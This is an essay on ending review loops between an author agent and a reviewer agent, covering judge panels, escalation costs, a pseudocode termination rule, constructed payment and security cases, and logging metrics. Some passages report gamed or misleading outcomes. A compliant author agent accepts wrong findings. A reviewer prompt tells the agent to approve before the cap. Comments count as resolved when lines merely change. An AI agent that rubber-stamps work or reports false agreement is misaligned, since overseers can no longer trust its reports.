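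Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) to calculate how many independent votes a panel is equivalent to, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families had a correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, a panel of three is equivalent to about 1.7. The nine judges were right on 72.0 per cent of the main test items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time.

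In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often did not select it. Letting the judges debate is not a dependable remedy, since *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that debates often make judgements worse, while panels usually improve them.

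A panel can therefore reduce chance variation, but it can't supply a fact that none of its members has. If most payment providers recognise repeated requests, nine models may all assume that this one does, and the orchestrator would then have a unanimous ruling with no document to support it.

Different models are more useful earlier, as reviewers. *Agentic Code Review* (2026), a post on Addy Osmani's website, cites an engineer who ran four review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 locations, and 93.4 per cent of these were flagged by only one tool. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found that a review by the model that wrote the work and a review by a different model together caught 56.7 per cent of planted errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two reviews by the writing model. Song could not verify some of the records, and the mixed pair did not clearly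 beat two reviews by the strongest outside model.

### What only a person can settle

A person with authority over the shop can rank the ban on double charges above the retry checklist, accept a risk on the shop's behalf and be accountable for the result. They may also know things that aren't in any file, such as the name of someone at the payment provider. *Agentic Code Review* adds that a model reviews existing code and rarely notices unwritten requirements.

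Human reviewers also miss bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on bugs that human reviewers had caught before a change was merged and on bugs found only afterwards. The top five findings from Claude Opus 5 covered 64.2 per cent of the bugs that human review had missed. A person ruling on a security finding may overlook the same kind of bug, so the drawbacks of escalating include the person's errors.

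### When escalating is worth the cost

The threshold formula for choosing a default extends to arbiters. As before, *p* is the chance that the objection is right, and *M* and *W* are the costs of wrongly dismissing and wrongly upholding it. *H* is the cost of using the arbiter, and *e* is the share of cases it gets wrong. Escalating then costs *H* + *e*(*pM* + (1 − *p*)*W*) on average, and it is worthwhile if this is less than the average cost of the better default.

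The table uses the invented costs from the two constructed examples, with *p* at 18 per cent. For the security finding, a wrong dismissal costs $900 and wrongly upholding it costs $100. For the retry, these costs are reversed. The arbiters' prices and error rates are also invented.

| Who decides | Price | Error rate | Security finding | Payment retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: dismiss | none | n/a | $159 | $18 |
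| Default: uphold | none | n/a | $82 | $741 |
| Software check | $2 | 2% | $7 | $17 |
| Third model | $1 | 30% | $73 | $229 |
| Person | $30 | 10% | $54 | $106 |

If no check exists, the orchestrator should send the security finding to a person, because that costs $54 rather than $82. It should dismiss the retry objection, because that costs $18 rather than $106. Contrast Security writes that escalating costs far less than releasing unresolved security problems, which fits the security example but would be poor advice for the retry.

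Dismissal would still be the better choice for the retry even if the arbiter were free. A 10 per cent error rate alone costs $76, because some of those errors add an unsafe retry at $900 each. A free arbiter would have to be wrong less than 2.3 per cent of the time to beat dismissal.

This assumes that the arbiter makes both kinds of error equally often. Suppose the shop tells the arbiter to order the retry only if the provider's documentation confirms that repeats are safe. If the arbiter upheld 1 per cent of wrong objections and dismissed 30 per cent of right ones, its errors would cost about $13 per dispute. Escalating would save money only if the arbiter itself cost less than about $5, which is possible for a model but not for a person. So an arbiter also needs a burden of proof for cases where the evidence leaves it unsure.

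Escalation is most valuable when *p* is close to the point where the two defaults cost the same, because a default is then least reliable. If a person costs $30 and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the shop should escalate the security finding when *p* is between about 5 and 33 per cent, and the retry when it is between 67 and 95 per cent. The price of escalating should include the cost of waiting. If holding the security fix for an afternoon costs the shop another $30, escalating costs $84 and upholding the finding is slightly cheaper.

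### Picking a side or writing a third answer

An arbiter that writes its own solution can find an answer that neither agent proposed. In *Debate, Not Voting*, which tested roughly 1,000 molecules, the Opus arbiter was right about 76 that none of the three programs had read correctly. On another 65, one of the programs was right and the arbiter was wrong. The gain was smaller in *Compute as Teacher* (2025), where a newly written answer was right and all the existing ones were wrong on about 1 per cent of questions.

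Whether it is better to write a new answer or choose an existing one depends on the task. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that combining several attempts was much better than choosing one for open-ended research, where each attempt has good parts. The difference was smaller for searches whose results were clearly right or wrong. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) instead favors choosing one answer. Its hypothesis is that blending averages good and bad answers, which can produce something worse than either.

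Retrying is closer to the second kind of task, since a compromise such as retrying only small payments would still charge some customers twice. A third answer also creates new work that no reviewer has read. In the study by Xiang and colleagues, the second model returned a final program instead of a ruling, and in one pairing it broke 11.2 per cent of the tasks.

A reasonable rule is for the arbiter to uphold the finding, dismiss it, or answer "neither" and briefly describe an acceptable change. In the payment case, that change might be a retry with a unique key, disabled until someone confirms that the provider recognises the key. The author agent then writes the change and the reviewer agent checks it, so the arbiter never has to judge its own work.

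Labour relations has a stricter rule called final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer without changing it. The rule is meant to change how people bargain. Suppose a union asks for a rise of 8 per cent and the employer offers 4. If both expect the arbitrator to split the difference, the union expects 6 per cent, and lowering its demand to 6 would reduce that to 5. Each side therefore has a reason to concede less before the hearing. Under final-offer arbitration, an extreme offer risks losing outright, so each side has a reason to move towards what the arbitrator might find fair.

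Language-model agents may not look ahead in this way. The proposers in Ali's bargaining games often made offers that another group vetoed, even when some plan would have benefited everyone. The rule would also force the arbiter to choose between two bad options if neither agent had thought of the unique key. Letting the arbiter answer "neither" avoids that, but the arbiter should not make a habit of compromising, because an agent could then gain by asking for more than it needs.

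### What the person should receive

A person who gets the whole log has to reconstruct the dispute before resolving it. The loop at Contrast Security ended with 37 unresolved findings, although the central question was what the old route should do with an email address. *Agentic Code Review* attributes much of the effort of reviewing agents' work to software discarding the agents' reasoning. It recommends recording what the agent was trying to do and which options it ruled out.

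The orchestrator should send one question, both positions, the evidence and the cost of each possible mistake. The payment case might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | If we send the provider the same charge twice with the same key, does the customer pay once? |
| Reviewer agent | Yes, because many providers work this way. Without a retry, a brief network failure loses the sale. |
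| Author agent | Nothing in the project's files confirms it. If it is false, a retry can charge the customer twice. |
| Evidence | The tests use a stand-in for the provider, and neither agent has the provider's documentation. |
| Cost of a mistake | A wrong "yes" costs about $900, and a wrong "no" costs about $100. |
| If you don't answer by 17:00 | The function goes live without a retry. |

The question is about the provider, not the code, so a payments specialist can answer it without reading the function. Asking "Should we add a retry?" would mix a fact about the provider with a judgement about risk, and two people might answer it for different reasons. If the dispute is about priorities, the orchestrator should ask whoever owns the rules which one comes first.

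Good preparation also lowers the person's error rate. In the security example, each percentage point of error costs about $2.40 per dispute, so a summary that reduced errors from 10 to 5 per cent would save $12 per dispute, far more than the cost of the tokens used to write it. Neither agent should write the summary alone, because each has a position to defend. The orchestrator can have each agent state its case within the same word limit and add the evidence from the log.

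The person's reply should go into the project's files along with the reason for it. A reply such as "The provider charges once per key, according to its documentation" settles later disputes about the same payment provider. If the person writes only "approved", the agents will have to argue again about the next payment function.

### When nobody answers

Escalations can cause a deadlock, although a dispute between an author and a reviewer agent isn't one in the strict sense. tianpan.co's *The Multi-Agent Deadlock That Hangs on Two Calendars* illustrates this with two agents that each need something from the other, where both requests require human approval. One waits in a chat channel for a person at lunch, and the other waits in a queue for someone on a customer call. Neither person knows about the other, and the work stops for nineteen hours until a customer complains.

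The payment loop could stop in the same way. Suppose the payments specialist won't answer the retry question until the security lead has approved the new log entry, and the security lead won't review the log entry until the function is final. The function can't be final until the specialist answers. If every escalation includes a record of what it is waiting for, the orchestrator can follow the links and report any chain that returns to its starting point. But people often don't write down what they are waiting for, so the orchestrator will miss some circular waits.

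A time limit ends the deadlocks that other checks miss, because it lets the orchestrator take the question back. This removes "no preemption", one of the four conditions for deadlock. A time limit also covers the much more common case of a person who is ill, busy or unaware of the message. tianpan.co warns that LangGraph, a framework for building agents, has no built-in expiry for interrupted sessions. If a designer adds a pause without a time limit, the session therefore waits forever by default.

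Before the limit expires, the orchestrator can remind the person or try a second one. After that, some rule has to decide what happens to the work, and that rule can cost more than asking saves. Suppose the orchestrator escalates the security finding and dismisses it if nobody replies. An answered escalation costs $54 on average and an unanswered one costs $159. If more than about 27 per cent go unanswered, it would be cheaper to uphold every such finding without asking anyone. If the orchestrator instead upholds the finding when nobody replies, escalating is cheaper than upholding without asking at any response rate, before counting the cost of the wait.

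Silence from reviewers is common enough to matter. *Agentic Code Review* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software to engineering teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3 per cent. According to the post, nobody decided to stop reviewing, but the volume of code grew faster than people could read it.

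Teams should therefore track the share of escalations that expire, and send fewer questions if it grows. An override such as Cloudflare's "break glass" lets a person step in without waiting for a question, but it does not help when everyone is too busy to look. A late answer is still useful. If the specialist confirms the next morning that the provider recognises keys, the orchestrator should reopen the retry finding with the new evidence, even though the function is already live.

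## A complete termination rule, worked through and checked in use

The pseudocode below is a full rule for the invented shop. The shop keeps a short list of harms that no release may cause, such as showing one customer's data to another. A finding is critical only if it matches the list, and a model or person outside the dispute decides whether it matches. Other findings are either ordinary, which also block the work, or minor, which don't.

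```
reason = "cap reached"                        # true unless something else ends the loop
findings = []                                 # each objection needs its own state
repeat for at most 3 rounds:                  # later rounds settle few disputes
  review = reviewer(work, findings)           # the list helps the reviewer mark repeats
  if the review failed or stopped early:
    reason = "error"; leave the loop          # an empty review is not approval
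  for each new finding f:
    set f.severity using the list of harms    # costs set the default, not the reviewer
    if round > 1, and f concerns unchanged work,
       and f has no evidence software can check:
      f.severity = minor                      # late doubts can't keep the loop open
    if f asks to undo the fix for g:
      undo it, reopen g, link f and g         # both agents see both demands
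  if no blocking finding is open or contested:
    reason = "agreement"; leave the loop      # the reviewer has read this version
  work = author(work, findings)               # each finding gets a fix or a reason
  if the round added no change, reason or evidence:
    reason = "no progress"; leave the loop    # repetition settles nothing

before every model call:                      # one round can hold hundreds of calls
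  if only a closing review still fits in 250,000 tokens or 45 minutes:
    reason = "budget spent"; leave the loop   # keeps enough to read the last revision

if reason is "error": hold the work, tell a person, log, stop    # quality is unknown
if the work changed after the last review:
  run a closing review; undo any damage       # no unread revision goes out
  if nothing blocking is left: reason = "agreement"
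for each blocking finding still open or contested:
  if f is critical, or the author never argued against f:
    f.state = escalated; ask a named person   # too costly, or nothing to dismiss
    if no answer in 4 working hours: hold the work       # silence is not consent
  else: f.state = dismissed                   # a needless change costs more here
log the terminal state, the reason and every finding     # later checks need all three
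```

The rule dismisses an ordinary finding only if the author agent has argued against it. In the Contrast Security run, the author agent tried to fix the email bypass and failed. A default that dismissed every open finding would have let through a fault that nobody disputed.

In the payment case, three rounds and a closing review need at least 194,000 tokens, so the token limit has to be higher than that. The clock stops while the loop waits for a person.

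Ordinary code should run all of this. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) reports that most of the agent frameworks it examined let a signal from the model end the loop, often with a step limit as a backstop. In one of its tests, the loop handed control back whenever the agent wrote a message without using a tool, and 45.5 per cent of runs stalled because the agent did this when it should have acted.

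### Three constructed cases

In the payment case, the author agent adds the order number in round one and disputes the finding about the missing retry. Both agents bring new arguments in round two, so the loop continues. In round three they repeat themselves, and the rule ends the loop for lack of progress. The round cap would have ended it at the same point, but the log now has the more exact reason. The reviewer agent has already read the current version, so the orchestrator skips the closing review. The missing retry is an ordinary finding that the author agent disputed, so the orchestrator dismisses it and keeps both arguments.

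In the security case, the reviewer agent reports that customers can read each other's addresses by changing the order number in a URL. The author agent replies that a separate login service already checks who owns the order. That service is not in the project's files. Neither agent adds anything in round two, so the loop ends. The finding is on the shop's list, and the orchestrator asks the security lead whether the login service makes this check. Nobody answers within four working hours, so the new page stays unreleased. Holding it back protects customers only if the current page does not have the same leak, so the question should mention the current page too.

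In the third case, the payment author gives in and adds the retry in round one. A fresh reviewer agent then objects that a retry could charge the customer twice. The objection concerns changed lines, so it is allowed to block. The orchestrator finds that resolving it would mean removing lines added for an earlier finding, so it removes them and shows both agents the two findings together. The author agent now explains why it shouldn't add the retry, and at the third review the reviewer agent withdraws the request for one.

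| Case | Rounds | What happened to the findings | Terminal state | The work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment retry | 3 | Order number fixed, retry dismissed | No progress | Released without a retry |
| Order page | 2 | Address leak escalated, no answer | Escalated | Held |
| Retry added, then challenged | 2, plus a third review | Retry request withdrawn, double charge fixed | Agreement | Released without a retry |

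Both payment cases end with the same code released, but only one ends with an unresolved disagreement. If the reviewer agent in the third case had also insisted on the retry, the orchestrator would have dismissed the request, and the code would again have been the same.

### How published loops compare

Published loops commonly cap review at three rounds. AgentArmy's *Autonomous PR Review Loop*, in which Claude answers comments from three review bots on GitHub, stops after three rounds by default. skills.sh's *review loop* also defaults to three, with one round for a "quick" review and five for a "thorough" one. *FilingLoop* (2026), which tests agents that review and revise company disclosures, allowed at most three exchanges in its main experiments.

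One published set of instructions for agents that answer GitHub Copilot's reviews deliberately sets no hard cap, because the round count doesn't show whether a round is productive or drifting. Its *Step 9* requires the agent to stop every tenth round, compare all the earlier changes with the original purpose, and then continue, revert the drifted changes or hand over to a person. The reason given is a real run that lasted 156 rounds and ended up reverting its own fixes. A script counts the rounds from GitHub's records, but the agent decides what to do, and it may be a poor judge of its own drift. A ten-round interval suits a long series of small repairs better than a dispute like the payment retry, where the agents have nothing new to offer by round three.

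The tests for a stuck loop differ more. ralphex (2026), a program that runs a coding agent through a written plan and then has the result reviewed, can end its external review after a chosen number of rounds with no code changes, but this option is off by default. *Multi-Agent Orchestration with Convergence Loops* describes a system that stops when recent review scores are less than three points apart. wystack-agent-kit's *Review Loop* sends recurring findings to a person, and *Step 4* of the Copilot instructions requires a hard stop when the agent is about to repeat an edit it has already reverted. The table applies each test to the constructed payment function, assuming that ralphex waits for two unchanged rounds and that the score test uses the last three scores.

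| Test | Ends the standoff | Catches the oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| ralphex: no change to the code | After round 3 | Never |
| *Multi-Agent Orchestration with Convergence Loops*: flat scores | Round 3 | Round 3, if both versions score alike |
| wystack-agent-kit: recurring finding | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| *Step 4*: repeated edit | Never | Round 3 |
| Combined rule | After round 3 | Round 2 |

The score test needs three scores before it can stop a run, so it saves no rounds under a cap of three and at most one under a cap of four. In that post's example run, one document scored 38, 55, 64, 67, 68 and 69, and the test stopped the run only at round six, although the post gives the usual cap as three or four. Under a cap of three, the combined rule's no-progress test likewise saves a round only when the agents are already repeating themselves in round two, as in the security case.

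wystack-agent-kit treats a serious fault inside an earlier fix as a sign that the fix was out of scope, and tells the agent to file a separate ticket. If the ticket covers only the new fault, the payment author's unsafe retry would stay in the code while the double charge waited on a list.

When the loop reaches its cap, AgentArmy opens an issue for a person but sets no deadline, so an unanswered question blocks the change indefinitely. In contrast, Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a commercial review service, says that findings are only advisory and that a merge can go ahead even when a review fails or times out. The documentation also suggests that later reviews suppress new minor comments and post only important findings. That rule filters by severity, so it would let through an important but mistaken objection to old code. The combined rule would block that objection because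 it filters by what has changed.

*FilingLoop* has a status the combined rule lacks, "awaiting company information", which keeps a finding in the record as deferred work. This describes the payment retry better than "dismissed", because the provider's document is missing and the author agent hasn't refuted the finding. The orchestrator can still release the function, but it should name the missing document in the dismissal so someone can reopen the finding when the document arrives.

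### What to log and watch

For each loop, the log needs to record the terminal state, why the rounds stopped, the number of rounds, the tokens used, and the working and waiting times. It also needs the model and prompt versions of both agents, so the team can tell which agents a later check measured. For each finding, it needs an identifier, the severity and who set it, the requested change, both sides' reasons, the evidence, and every change of state with the round in which it happened.

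The code that stops the loop should also record why it stopped. An earlier version of the system in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* worked out the reason afterwards in separate code that applied the checks in a different order, so the recorded reason could differ from the actual one. Shrivastava replaced both pieces of code with a single function. podcast-pipeline also locks the outcome, the last round and the reason so that a later run can't overwrite them.

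| Measure | How to calculate it | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Loops ended by the cap | "Cap reached" as a share of all loops | Too few rounds, or a reviewer agent that always finds something new |
| Loops ended with blocking findings unsettled | Loops with a dismissed or escalated blocking finding, as a share of all loops | The defaults and the arbiters are deciding more of the work |
| Repeat findings | Findings that match one from an earlier round or loop, as a share of all findings | Failed repairs, or dismissed objections coming back |
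| Time spent waiting for people | Median and longest wait, and the share of questions that expire | Too many questions, or the wrong person |

The most useful of these is the share of loops that ended with blocking findings unsettled. It includes loops that stopped for lack of progress or money, while the share of loops ended by the cap leaves those out. In the three constructed cases, no loop was ended by the cap, but two ended with a blocking finding unsettled.

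Preventing repeat findings requires a record that lasts beyond one loop. In *Multi-agent review loop*, a GitHub discussion, a user complained that false alarms came back because the reviewers had no memory of earlier iterations. One participant fixed the problem with a log for each branch, which every review step read before starting. The payment shop would have the same problem next week, when the reviewer agent finds that the new refund function has no retry either.

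### Checking the default on 50 disputes

The default for ordinary findings depends on *p*, the share of stuck disputes in which the reviewer agent is right. To estimate *p*, the shop draws 50 stuck disputes at random from the log and asks experts which side was right, without telling them which side won. In this hypothetical check, the experts judge the reviewer agent to be right in 9 of the 50, or 18 per cent.

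The sample is small, so the estimate needs a range. The Wilson interval is a standard formula for a share *s* measured on *n* cases. With *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it is

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 9 in 50 this gives 0.203 ± 0.105, or about 10 to 31 per cent. The shop compares this range with the threshold above which upholding an objection costs less than dismissing it.

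| Threshold | Example | What the check settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Address leak | Leans towards upholding, but the range reaches the threshold |
| 0.5 | Both mistakes cost the same | Dismiss |
| 0.9 | Payment retry | Dismiss, by a wide margin |

At the 0.1 threshold, the costs are a better guide than the range alone. With the security example's invented figures, at the bottom of the range upholding costs about $2 more per dispute than dismissing, and at the top it costs about $208 less, so upholding is the better choice of the two. Asking a person is better still, because under the earlier figures escalating this finding was the best option whenever *p* was between about 5 and 33 per cent.

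Expert mistakes weaken this conclusion. Suppose the experts misjudge one dispute in ten, in either direction. If the reviewer agent were right in 5 of the 50, the experts would on average miss 0.5 of those and wrongly credit it with 4.5 of the other 45, for a total of 9. The true share would then be 10 per cent, which is the threshold, with a range from zero to about 26 per cent. The result would still support the defaults at 0.5 and 0.9, but not the one at 0.1. Having two experts judge separately and then discuss their disagreements should reduce these mistakes.

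The 50 disputes also mix different kinds of finding. If only five of them concerned security and the reviewer agent was right in one, the range for security alone would run from 4 to 62 per cent. A team that wants to check its security default needs a separate sample of security disputes. In the settling model used earlier to choose the cap, 16 per cent of disputes were still open after three rounds, so collecting even 50 stuck disputes would require more than 300 disputes in total.

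A model could judge the sample more cheaply, but the choice of model matters a lot. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) compared model judges with experts on repeatedly revised advice for rice growers. The best judge came within one round of the experts' favourite version in 87.5 per cent of the score series, while the worst, which was the model that had written the advice, did so in 12.5 per cent.

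The team has to repeat the check whenever it changes either agent's model or prompt. In the invented examples used to choose the default, *p* rose from 18 to 52 per cent when the author agent conceded fewer valid objections, which would reverse the default at the 0.5 threshold. Gibbs (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, likewise advises requalifying checks as agents change, though he reports no measured savings. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* describes a setup in which a tech lead rates the reviewer's findings once a month, which is useful but does not replace a sample of stuck disputes.

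### Misreadings to guard against

The number of findings can fall because the author agent gives in, which was the early problem in Lopopolo's loop at OpenAI. This won't show up in the sample of stuck disputes, because a conceded finding never gets stuck. The experts should also judge 50 findings that the author agent accepted. In the invented examples, the careful author agent accepts 54 right findings and 12 wrong ones, so about 9 of the 50 would be mistakes. The compliant one accepts 57 right and 36 wrong, so about 19 would be mistakes, even though its loops appear to run more smoothly.

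A reviewer agent can be more precise without improving the work. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, a study of agents solving mathematics problems, 86.1 per cent of the reviewer's warnings were correct in one arrangement, compared with 64.4 per cent in an open discussion among agents. But the reviewer's correct criticisms were much less likely to change the next answer, and that arrangement solved fewer of the harder problems. A team should track how many of the reviewer's correct findings lead to a repair, as well as its precision.

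A comment may be marked as resolved only because the line it refers to has changed. AgentArmy works this way, although at least one bot must have reviewed the newest version before the loop can finish. Under this rule, the payment author could reword the charge request without adding a retry, and the old comment would no longer count. The log should mark a finding as fixed only when the reviewer agent has checked that finding against the new version.

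A low share of loops ended by the cap can also be misleading if the reviewer agent's prompt tells it to approve before the cap is reached, as in the AG2 example. If many agreements come in the last allowed round, with no change to the work and no new evidence, those logs are worth reading.

Macedo recommends tracking cost per accepted change, which is the money or tokens spent divided by the number of changes that survive verification. He considers a loop healthy if this figure is low and steady or falling. But the figure also falls when a more generous default lets more unverified work through and the team counts that work as accepted. If it costs $3 to run each change through the loop and 60 of 100 changes end in agreement, each accepted change costs $5. Counting 30 more that shipped after an objection was dismissed lowers the figure to $3.33 without improving any of the code.
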